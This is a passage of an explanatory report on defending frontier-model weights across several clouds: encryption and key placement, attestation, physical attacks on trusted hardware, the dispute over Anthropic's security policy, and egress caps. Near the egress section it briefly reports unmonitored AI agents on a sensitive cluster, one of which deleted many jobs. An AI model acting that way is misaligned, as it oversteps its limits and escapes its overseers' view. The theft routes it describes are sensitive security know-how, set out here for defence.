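2. The job encrypts the checkpoint with the data key, using AES-256. This is a symmetric cipher, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts.
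3. The job writes the result to a delivery bucket and erases the readable data key from memory.
4. A separate copying job sends the encrypted files to Google. It can read only the delivery bucket and has no permission to use the master key.
5. The company sends the wrapped key by another route, for example to a small database that only the serving machines can read.
6. A serving machine at Google collects both, asks the key service to unwrap the data key, and decrypts the files as it loads the model.

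The split between the two jobs matters because only the copying job has a connection to the outside. A thief who takes it over can still send the files to a personal Google bucket but can't read them. A wrapped key is useless without the master key, so many tools store it next to the file. Sending the wrapped key separately keeps it from a thief who copies the whole bucket, which helps if someone later misconfigures the master key's permissions.

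Engineers usually run AES in a mode called GCM, which also detects changes to the data. One GCM operation can encrypt at most about 69 GB, so the job has to divide a 2 TB checkpoint into at least 30 pieces. It should bind each piece's number and the total count to the encryption, so that nobody can reorder the pieces or leave one out. Encryption takes little time compared with a training run. If one processor core encrypts 2 GB per second, an assumed figure, it needs

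2,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes,

and several cores can work on different pieces at once.

### Why default storage encryption does not help

AWS and Google already encrypt every file in their storage using envelope encryption. This protects the files if someone steals a disk from a data centre. But when an authorised program requests a file, the provider decrypts it before sending it, so the other cloud receives a readable copy.

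Default encryption does not stop a thief who has taken over a copying job, because AWS treats the thief as an authorised reader.

The company can tell AWS to encrypt a bucket with a master key that the company manages. Anyone reading the weights then needs permission to use the key as well as to read the bucket, so a mistake in the bucket's policy no longer exposes the weights by itself. But the copying job needs both permissions, so a thief who controls the job has both. Moving the master key outside AWS doesn't stop such a thief as long as AWS's storage service does the decrypting.

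### Three places for the master key

The company can keep the master key in the training cloud's key service, in the serving cloud's, or in a key manager outside both. AWS External Key Store and Google Cloud External Key Manager support the third option by connecting the cloud's key service to hardware that the company or a specialist firm runs.

When a program asks AWS to unwrap a data key held this way, AWS forwards the request and the program's identity to the outside manager, which can apply its own rules and refuse the request. AWS also encrypts each data key twice, once with its own key and once with the outside manager's key, so neither party can unwrap it alone. Google can attach a reason to each request, such as a customer's own access or a legal demand on Google.

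The table takes a checkpoint that the company trained on AWS and serves from Google.

| Where the master key is | Who can decrypt the copy at Google | What an outage of the key service stops | What one compromised administrator obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's key service | Identities that the AWS key policy admits, including the serving job at Google | New serving machines at Google, even if Google itself is working | At Google, the weights, by running a program as the serving job. At AWS, the original weights |
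| Google's key service | Identities that Google's key permissions admit | New serving machines at Google | At Google, the weights. At AWS, the original weights |
| An outside key manager | Identities that both the cloud and the manager admit | New serving machines in every cloud that relies on the manager | At the manager, keys but no files. At Google, the weights, by running a program as the serving job. At AWS, the original weights |

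A Google administrator who can run programs as the serving job gets the weights in all three cases, because the serving job has to be able to decrypt them. If the key is at AWS or with an outside manager, the company can refuse further requests from Google while it investigates, but if the key is at Google, the same administrator might also control its permissions. Releasing keys only to machines that have passed attestation would make it harder to pose as the serving job.

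The cloud provider might also decrypt the checkpoints. AWS and Google keep master keys in hardware designed to stop their own staff from extracting them, and the company has to trust that design. An outside key manager removes some of the need for this trust, but the serving machines in Google's data centre still hold the decrypted weights in memory.

If the outside key manager goes down, machines that have already loaded the model can keep answering users, but new or restarted machines have to request the data key before they can load it. AWS allows an outside manager only 250 milliseconds to respond, so the manager has to be close by as well as reliable. After a few failures, an engineer might be tempted to save the unencrypted data key on the serving machines' disks, which would undo most of the protection. Running a second copy of the key manager is better, though that copy also has to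 be guarded.

The key's location also affects how the encrypting job reaches it. A job on AWS can reach AWS's key service without leaving the company's network. To use Google's, it needs either a narrow connection to Google or a public key, which can encrypt a data key but not decrypt one. Because AWS adds its own layer of encryption, Google can't unwrap a data key that AWS wrapped, even if both use the same outside key manager. The company therefore has to wrap the data key separately for each cloud or have its jobs contact the key manager directly.

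For a few extremely valuable files, an outside key manager is probably worth the trouble if the company can keep it running. Otherwise, AWS's key service protects better against a break-in at Google, while Google's is more dependable for keeping the model online.

### From a stolen file to usable weights

Suppose a thief steals a credential that can read the serving bucket at Google, and downloads the encrypted checkpoint. AES-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to find the right one. The thief does learn the size of the files, and could infer from 2 TB that the model has about a trillion parameters. Beyond that, the thief can only keep the files and hope to get the key later.

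Now suppose the thief also obtains another Google credential. If it belongs to a backup program with no access to the master key, the thief still can't decrypt the checkpoint. If it belongs to the serving job, the thief can fetch the wrapped key and send it to the key service, which returns the data key. The thief can then decrypt the checkpoint on any computer, without contacting either cloud again. A system that watches for large transfers wouldn't detect the theft of the data key, which is only 32 bytes.

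AWS credentials also vary in how much access they give. The copying job's role can read only encrypted files. The encrypting job needs permission to create data keys but not to unwrap old ones, so the company should withhold the latter. That job still reads the original checkpoint, which encryption for transfer doesn't protect, so a thief who controls the job can read the weights directly. An AWS administrator can usually do the same.

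### Changing and destroying keys

Companies regularly replace, or rotate, their master keys. AWS can do this automatically, once a year by default. It then encrypts new data keys with the new version of the master key and keeps the old versions so that customers can still open older files. Rotation doesn't change the encrypted checkpoint.

Rotation alone therefore does little about a stolen checkpoint. If a thief has the old wrapped key and can still use the key service, the service will unwrap it with the old version. The company has to go further:

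- It can rewrap the data key, which means decrypting it with the old master key and encrypting it with a new one. This involves 32 bytes rather than 2 TB. If the company then destroys the old master key, the thief's wrapped key becomes useless.
- If the thief may already have the readable data key, the company can encrypt the checkpoint again with a new data key. That protects later copies, but the thief can still open the stolen one.

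If a company uses a separate master key for each host, it can destroy a host's key when it stops using that host. Every encrypted checkpoint there then becomes unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups and others the company cannot reach, as long as nobody has kept the data keys.

Destroying a key doesn't affect copies that have already been decrypted, such as a model in a serving machine's memory, a readable checkpoint on its disk, or a thief's decrypted copy. The company can therefore rely on destruction only if it knows which machines unwrapped the data key and what they did with it.

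Destroying a key also takes time. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, and Google's default is 30. The key stops working when the period starts, but an administrator with the right permission can restore it before the period ends. If the company uses an outside key manager, it also has to find and destroy every backup of the key.

### The NSA's warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems", which AI companies had reported to the government. It urged operators of classified and military systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

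The NSA did not say which algorithms the discoveries affect. The best clue is the technical advisory it issued the same day. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes its instructions to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists. The examples include:

- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, for key exchange or signatures
- EdDSA, a family of signature methods
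- DSA and outdated Diffie-Hellman groups, which are older public-key methods
- pairing-based cryptography

Many public-key methods are based on elliptic curves. The advisory's wording excludes P-256 and, by implication, X25519, the two curves that secure most connections not yet using post-quantum methods. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He notes that the NSA does not name RSA, another widely used public-key method, as a concern. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mention no sudden progress in building quantum ones.

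The NSA might have written much the same list without any new discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway.

Browser makers' next steps favour Valsorda's reading. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says Mozilla understands that there has been a substantial advance against at least one widely deployed public-key system, using classical rather than quantum methods, though nobody has told Mozilla the details. Firefox will now prefer P-384 to X25519 and P-256 when a post-quantum method is unavailable. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Neither company has published an attack, so the weakness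 of 256-bit curves is a strong inference rather than an established fact.

Earlier that week, Anthropic had published a separate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum methods. A US official said the NSA's warning concerns a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that Anthropic's attack falls far short of breaking current standards, iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports.

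### What recorded transfers would reveal

An HTTPS connection begins with a key exchange, in which the two ends send each other public values and use them to work out a shared secret. They then encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES, using keys derived from that secret. An attacker who can break the key exchange can work out the same keys and decrypt the data without breaking AES.

The attacker can record the encrypted transfer now and decrypt it later. The NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a strategy that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later". A recorded 2 TB transfer fits on a single large drive.

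Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than today's public-key methods. The advisory's appendix still lists AES-256, according to UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*. The US standards body NIST plans to retire quantum-vulnerable public-key methods by 2035 but expects its approved symmetric ones to remain adequate, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. If the company encrypts a checkpoint with AES-256 before sending it, the checkpoint should therefore stay secret even if someone breaks the connection's encryption, unless the data key is also exposed.

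When a key service unwraps a data key, it sends the readable key back over an HTTPS connection. If the master key is at AWS and the serving machine is at Google, this connection crosses between clouds. An attacker who recorded both the encrypted checkpoint and the key service's reply could break the encryption on the reply and use the data key to decrypt the checkpoint.

| What the attacker recorded | What a broken key exchange reveals |
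|---|---|
| A readable checkpoint sent over HTTPS | The weights |
| An encrypted checkpoint, but no connection that carried the data key | Encrypted files |
| An encrypted checkpoint, and the reply that carried its data key | The weights |

Destroying the master key afterwards would not help in the third case, because the attacker doesn't need it. Similarly, an attacker who recorded a data key wrapped with a vulnerable public key could unwrap it directly. A private link with MACsec makes recording harder for an outsider, but the company shouldn't depend on it alone.

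How much this matters depends on who can carry out the attack and how soon. A model loses value as better ones appear, so a recording that takes ten years to decrypt may be worth little by then. But Mozilla's engineers assume that well-resourced states might already be able to break at least one widely deployed public-key system. They call this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. A frontier model's weights would be such a target.

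The company can protect future transfers with a hybrid key exchange, which combines a conventional method with a post-quantum one. The most widely available is X25519MLKEM768. An attacker has to break both X25519 and ML-KEM, the post-quantum part, so the connection stays secure if only X25519 fails. Its security would then depend on ML-KEM alone. Because ML-KEM is based on lattices, Anthropic's result is a reason to also keep the checkpoint's own layer of AES encryption.

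Hybrid key exchange requires TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol behind HTTPS, and works only if both ends support it. Google's transfer service uses TLS 1.3 over the public internet, but that doesn't guarantee a hybrid exchange. Mozilla says 52 per cent of the secure connections Firefox starts already have post-quantum protection, and that a lack of server support limits the rest. The company should check which key exchange its jobs negotiate with each storage service and, above all, with the key service. Where a hybrid exchange isn't available, Mozilla recommends P-384 as a stopgap.

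An attacker who can forge signatures now could pose as a server or forge a job's identity token. Breaking the signature method later doesn't expose past transfers, because a recorded signature contains no secret data. AWS signs the tokens it issues for Google with RSA, which the NSA did not single out. Google also accepts tokens signed with ES256, which uses P-256, so a company that relies on another token issuer should check which method that issuer uses.

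## What the hosting provider can reach

Encryption protects a checkpoint until a serving machine loads it. The weights are then readable in the memory of a machine that the cloud provider usually owns, so with each added provider, more staff and hardware might be able to reach them. Confidential computing, which uses chip features to keep a machine's owner out of its memory, greatly reduces this exposure. But only some of the chips that run Claude are known to support it, so Anthropic probably can't rely on it everywhere.

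### Who can read a machine's memory

On an ordinary cloud server, several layers of software can read whatever is in memory. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* lists the operating system, the provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor, which lets several customers' virtual machines share one server. Anyone who controls one of these layers can copy the weights, whether they work for the provider or have broken into its systems. Someone who can open the server has other ways to copy them, such as attaching equipment to the memory.

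A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the machine that the processor isolates so that the hypervisor and other outside software can't read the data in it or change the code that runs there. Intel and AMD have sold server processors with some form of TEE for years.

But most of a language model's computation runs on an accelerator, such as a GPU or TPU, which has its own memory. If the TEE covers only the main processor, it stops protecting the weights once they reach the accelerator.

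### How attestation releases a key

Suppose the company trains a model on AWS and serves it from NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. It wants to release the checkpoint's data key only to its own serving software, running in a TEE. It can do this through attestation, the hardware's signed statement about its software. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The company's engineers build the serving software and calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. They store the hash in the key service's rules.
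2. When the machine at Google starts, its hardware measures the software by calculating the hash of what it loads.
3. The software in the TEE creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the key service for a random number.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU signs a statement of its own.
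5. The key service checks that both signatures come from genuine chips, that the measurement matches the stored hash and that the random number is the one it has just sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement.
6. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it.
7. The software decrypts the data key and then the weights, all in protected memory.

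A Google administrator could intercept the message in step 6 but couldn't read it, because the private key never leaves the TEE. If the administrator started a different program, such as one that saves the weights to disk, its measurement wouldn't match and the key service would refuse the request.

Attestation shows which software is running, but an approved program with a flaw that lets a user extract the weights will still pass every check. For SL4, the level meant to withstand most state attackers, RAND therefore wanted the TEE to run only audited, signed code that can output the model's replies and nothing else. RAND also wanted the TEE to resist physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights to be created in the TEE and stored only there. This key requirement is stricter than the exchange above, in which the key service can also recover the key. It also complicates sending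 one checkpoint to several hosts, because each host would need a copy encrypted with a different key.

The company also has to control who can change the stored hash. Every software update produces a new hash, so somebody has to approve hashes regularly. An insider who can add one can authorise a program that copies the weights. The key service should also be outside the host's control, because otherwise the company is relying on Google to check its own machines.

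### Which accelerators support it

Jang, who wrote in early 2026, found that NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself.

| Accelerator | On-chip support, early 2026 | What it offers, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Yes, since July 2023 | Controls access to GPU memory but does not encrypt it, and does not support large training runs |
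| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes | Also encrypts traffic between GPUs that work on one model |
| Google TPU | No | The latest version checks its own software at start-up, but does not encrypt its memory |
| AWS Trainium | No | AWS isolates the machine and can attest its software, but the chip does not encrypt its memory |
| AMD Instinct | No | Can connect to a TEE on an AMD processor, and depends on that processor and the link between them |

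A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not support confidential computing, and told Jang that Google might add the feature to its roadmap if demand grew. Google DeepMind had already included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework in May 2024. Google or Amazon may have added support later in 2026, so a developer should check the current documentation for each chip generation.

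If one serving cloud lacks support, the company has three choices. It can release the key after checking only the main processor, which leaves the weights exposed in the accelerator. It can keep its most valuable models off those machines. Or it can rely on the provider's ordinary controls over its own staff. Keeping the models off those machines would be expensive for Anthropic, because much of the capacity it has committed to pay for is TPUs and Trainium.

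### Anthropic's design for a hostile host

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a white paper on confidential inference, which means running a model inside a TEE. According to Jang, the paper assumes that an attacker fully controls every machine in the system, including those that host the TEEs. This is close to assuming that the cloud provider itself is trying to steal the weights.

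The paper's preferred design puts the TEE in the accelerator. The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts its output before sending it back. For chips that can't do this, Anthropic and Pattern Labs describe a fallback in which a TEE on the main processor acts as a bridge to the accelerator. They concede that the fallback isn't fully secure and may be open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from clues such as timing.

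The paper describes a design, so it doesn't show what Anthropic uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls that protect model weights. Confidential computing is not among them, though Anthropic might still use it on NVIDIA GPUs. Half of the controls cover Anthropic employees' devices, logins and approvals, and these would do little to stop an engineer at a cloud provider.

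### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on server TEEs, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens a server and puts a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory, but the attacker can use the device to observe or tamper with the encrypted data and exploit patterns in it. The researchers built their devices for less than $1,000.

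Some of the researchers recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation statements, which was the most serious result for model weights. A thief with such a key can sign a false statement for an ordinary, unprotected machine. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the key service sends the data key. The thief may not have to touch the servers that run the model, because the key from a chip of the same type bought elsewhere could be enough. The company can make this harder by accepting statements only from individual chips it knows are in its own racks.

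Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand attacks that require physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for most customers, but a cloud provider always has physical access to its own servers, so the company still has to depend on the provider's locks, cameras and staff checks. Even so, a TEE limits the people who could reach the weights to those who can open a server unnoticed, rather than anyone with a powerful enough login.

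### Rented machines and provider-run platforms

A developer can serve a model from machines it controls or through a provider's platform, such as Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. The choice determines whose software handles the decrypted weights.

| Arrangement | Who runs the serving software | Who might read the decrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines in the developer's own cloud organisation | The developer | The developer, and provider staff who can get into the hypervisor or the hardware |
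| Whole servers that the developer manages in someone else's building | The developer | The developer, and site staff who can open the servers |
| A provider's platform that runs the model | The provider | Provider staff who can change or get into the serving system |
| A provider's platform that passes requests to the developer | The developer | The same people as for the developer's own servers |

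Bedrock is an example of the third arrangement. According to AWS's documentation, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they can't read the prompts of Bedrock's customers. They also can't inspect the machines or logs to check on their own weights.

A provider can use TEEs on its own platform, but the software inside them is then the provider's. The developer would have to approve the hash of a program that another company wrote and updates, and this approval would mean little unless the developer could see the source code.

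It is less clear who holds the weights on the other two platforms. Anthropic lists Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, alongside its own direct service, as places where customers can use Claude, but the list does not show who operates the machines behind each one. Anthropic also lists Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where only people with security clearances can use it.

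### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude would be available on Foundry. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded with a post arguing that Anthropic was probably violating its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments.

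The policy promised protection at a level called ASL-3 for Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Customers can use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and now through Microsoft, so the weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
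2. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. They could alter access logs, or secretly redirect a new copy of the model to a different server.
3. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from memory. Anthropic's own white paper listed the precautions needed to prevent this, and most were not standard practice.
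4. Anthropic was therefore not protected against corporate espionage teams at three of the world's largest companies.

The first step is weaker than the others, because a listing on Foundry doesn't show that the weights are in Microsoft's data centres. But the argument still holds if at least one provider hosts the weights.

Clinton answered that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments without exception, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His answer doesn't fully address Habryka's argument, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere and still be unable to stop a host's executives. Habryka asked whether the protections would stop them. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", had dealt with the concern.

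The scope of the exclusion depended on who counted as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Habryka and the people he consulted took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic, so the exclusion would not cover a Google executive. If it did cover the hosts' staff, he estimated, it would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

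Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He thought it natural to count outsiders with authorised access as insiders, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. But he said he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. Habryka pointed out that, on this narrower reading, a cloud executive without authorisation is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise applies.

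The remaining disagreement was whether unauthorised staff at a host could get the weights out. Karnofsky guessed that this would be quite difficult but was not confident. Another commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, which AWS designed to give its own staff no way to reach customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Habryka replied that a mildly sophisticated team could still read the weights if it had unlimited access to the hardware. AWS's and Habryka's claims are compatible, since Nitro mainly keeps out staff who try to get access through software, and the 2025 attacks needed a device inside the server.

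Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer on this point. Anthropic has since rewritten it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but no longer lists attackers in detail. That detail is now in Anthropic's risk reports. The second report came out in August, and the best available summary of its security appendix is *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the cybersecurity blog rud.is.

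| Document | Attackers it covers | Attackers it excludes | What bears on cloud providers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, untargeted state campaigns | Targeted state attacks, about ten other very capable groups, sophisticated insiders | Defines insiders by access, without naming their employer |
| February 2026 risk report | Most non-state attackers, including corporate espionage, and unsophisticated insiders | The same three groups | Repeats the definition by access |
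| Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Gives no list for ASL-3 | Repeats the 2025 exclusion in its record of changes | Justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model |
| August 2026 risk report, as rud.is summarises it | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate espionage | Sophisticated insiders, state attackers with new exploits | Expects more exposure as Anthropic adds providers with uneven security |

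The word "employees" favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model don't significantly affect the risk, and it did not mention the much larger workforces of its hosts. The two risk reports cover corporate espionage but exclude sophisticated insiders, and a thief at a cloud provider could fall into either group. Version 3.4 requires a designated Anthropic officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic could settle what it has promised by stating in the policy or a risk report which group the hosts' staff belong to, though this would not show whether its protections would work.

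### Hosts that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that these companies are both its suppliers and its competitors, and might restrict its computing capacity or raise the price. The article still contains a text generator's note about its own length, so its exact wording deserves little trust. The warning concerns losing access to computers, which is a separate risk from losing the weights.

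SpaceXAI, which has agreed to rent NVIDIA GPUs to Anthropic, develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude. Press coverage of the agreement gives the price and the term, but not who operates the machines or who can enter the buildings. Anthropic may be able to use NVIDIA's confidential computing there, if SpaceXAI's machines support it and are set up for it. NVIDIA's hardware, rather than hardware designed by the host, would then sign the GPU's attestation report. Google and Amazon design the TPUs and Trainium chips they host, so a developer that distrusts its host might be able to verify more at SpaceXAI.

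A rival could use stolen weights to study the model's architecture, or to train its own model on unlimited output from the stolen one. Anthropic tries to stop customers from training their own models on its models' output. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects theft to become relatively more attractive as it closes off such legitimate routes.

The deterrents are also strong. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, said that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony and would permanently damage the company responsible. A cloud provider caught stealing from one customer would alarm all the others. Habryka compared the scenario to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests despite enormous consequences. He guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. An employee acting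 alone or on behalf of a government seems a more plausible thief than a company acting on its executives' orders.

### Are weights only as safe as the weakest site?

Jang writes that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in, and Habryka makes nearly the same claim about compute providers. Every host needs a working copy of the same weights, so a thief can steal the model from any one of them. Giving each host its own encryption key doesn't change this, because each key decrypts a copy of the same model.

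If anything, the claim is too optimistic. Suppose a developer uses six hosts. At five of them the chance of a theft in a given year is 1 per cent, and at the sixth it is 10 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.90) ≈ 0.144, or about 14 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but the total is always higher than the risk at the weakest host alone, because the other hosts add to it. Improving the sixth host to match the rest would cut the total to about 6 per cent. Even making one of the other five perfectly secure would only cut it to about 13.5 per cent. The developer should therefore improve the weakest host first.

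The weakest host is hard to identify because it depends on the attacker. A criminal group would look for the host with the worst-maintained software. A dishonest executive at a hosting company can reach only that company's data centres, and a government has most power over sites on its own territory. The risks are also not fully independent. An Anthropic administrator who can read the weights at every host is a weakness in all of them, and better security at any single provider won't fix that.

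The weakest point may also be a company that doesn't host the model. According to rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an access key. They could use several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that nobody had reached the weights.

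The claim holds only for weights stored at the weak site. If a developer sends a small or older model there and keeps its best model elsewhere, a theft from that site exposes only the lesser model. A well-defended site also protects only its own copy. For example, the most capable version of Claude Gov in February 2026 was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially. The clearances and isolated networks around AWS's Top Secret cloud protect the changes Anthropic made for government users, but a thief who wanted Sonnet 4.5 itself could look for a copy in an ordinary data centre.

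## Limits on how much data can leave

A thief who has readable weights, whether from a training machine or from a serving machine's memory, still has to get about 2 TB out of the network. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave, so the transfer takes days rather than minutes and the developer has time to notice. But a developer that serves from several clouds has to send the same 2 TB to each of them, and the limit slows those transfers too.

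### How long 2 TB takes to leave

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. Under a cap of 10 Mbps, the transfer takes

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

| Speed | Example | Time to move 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | The fastest link Google Cloud offers to AWS through the newer joint service | 160 seconds |
| 500 Mbps | AWS's free interconnect tier | About 9 hours |
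| 10 Mbps | A strict egress cap | About 18.5 days |

These times assume the thief uses the link's whole capacity from start to finish. A thief who shares the link with other traffic or stays below the cap takes longer.

The cap has to cover the whole network. If each machine had its own 10 Mbps allowance, a thief who controlled 100 machines could send 1 Gbps and finish copying the weights in about four and a half hours. The company should also enforce the cap on a gateway outside those machines, since a thief who controls a machine can remove any limit set on it.

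The cap does not slow direct downloads from the provider's storage or copies made by a provider's transfer service, so bucket policies and restrictions on transfer jobs still have to block those routes.

Slowing a theft helps only if somebody notices it. If the company has a 10 per cent chance each day of spotting the thief, its chance over 18.5 days is about 86 per cent. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance over the same period is less than 2 per cent, so the cap achieves almost nothing.

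A cap at the edge of the network limits how fast every program behind it can send data out, including programs that nobody is monitoring. Even a well-funded developer can overlook such programs. rud.is describes an incident in which AI agents ran unmonitored on an Anthropic cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, but a thief copying files would give no such warning.

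### What Anthropic has disclosed

The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 included egress bandwidth controls, which limit outbound traffic. Anthropic explained that with these limits, the large size of the weights helps the defender, because its systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had deeply compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before being caught. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to examine how data left its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

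Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, puts egress controls first in its list of ten. It describes them as network-level limits on transfer rates out of sensitive environments, which make stealing multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is more modest than the goal Anthropic set in 2025. The description omits the speed of the cap and how legitimate deliveries get past it.

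According to the same list, Anthropic also uses the cloud providers' own policies to stop anyone writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. These policies block the destinations they can recognise, and the bandwidth cap slows traffic to all others, including another cloud.

The August 2026 risk report still listed egress limits among its ten controls, according to rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have exceptions, though a developer that delivers weights to several clouds almost certainly needs some.

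### A fast route for checkpoints and a low cap for the rest

If a developer trains on AWS and caps its whole training network at 10 Mbps, delivering a new model to one outside host takes 18.5 days. Delivering it to six takes 111 days, and a newer model might be ready by then. Raising the cap to 10 Gbps cuts each delivery to about 27 minutes, but an attacker could then steal the model just as quickly.

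The usual answer is to give checkpoints a fast route of their own and to cap everything else. It could work like this:

1. The training machines are on a network whose only exit is a gateway capped at 10 Mbps. This leaves room for logs and monitoring data.
2. A separate transfer host has the fast link to the serving cloud. It can read only a delivery bucket of encrypted checkpoints.
3. Before a delivery, the company gives the host an allowance of 2 TB, plus a small margin for parts that it has to send again.
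4. A meter outside the host counts the bytes going to each destination and closes the route when the allowance runs out.

An attacker who reaches the fast route can send out a full copy at 100 Gbps in 160 seconds, probably before anyone has read the alert, so the meter has to close the route automatically. Once the real delivery has used its 2 TB, the attacker can send only the margin, which is 20 GB if the margin is 1 per cent.

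The attacker could also use the allowance to send out a stolen copy before the real delivery. The delivery would then fail partway, which would clearly alert the company, but only after the copy had left. To prevent this, the company has to restrict the route to one approved destination. Encrypting the checkpoints beforehand also helps.

The company would probably have to build the meter and the automatic cut-off itself. It also has to keep the two routes separate. If a training machine can reach the transfer host, a thief on that machine can send the host readable weights and bypass the 10 Mbps gateway.

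A model that the developer keeps for its own use is easier to confine. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model, called Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. The weights of such a model don't have to go to customer platforms such as Bedrock or Foundry, so a developer could keep them in one cloud with no fast outbound connection. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic does this. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises Anthropic for still protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 level.

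Every serving cloud needs a cap on outbound data too, because each holds a readable copy of the weights in memory. The developer can set the cap on serving machines it runs itself, but on a platform like Bedrock, where AWS operates the accounts, AWS would have to set it.

### How compression shortens a theft

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how small a stolen copy could be. Developers already compress models by up to about four times with little loss to make serving cheaper, but their compressed models have to be ready to run. A thief can compress the weights more, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it with some further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

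Brown and colleagues measured the loss of quality on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
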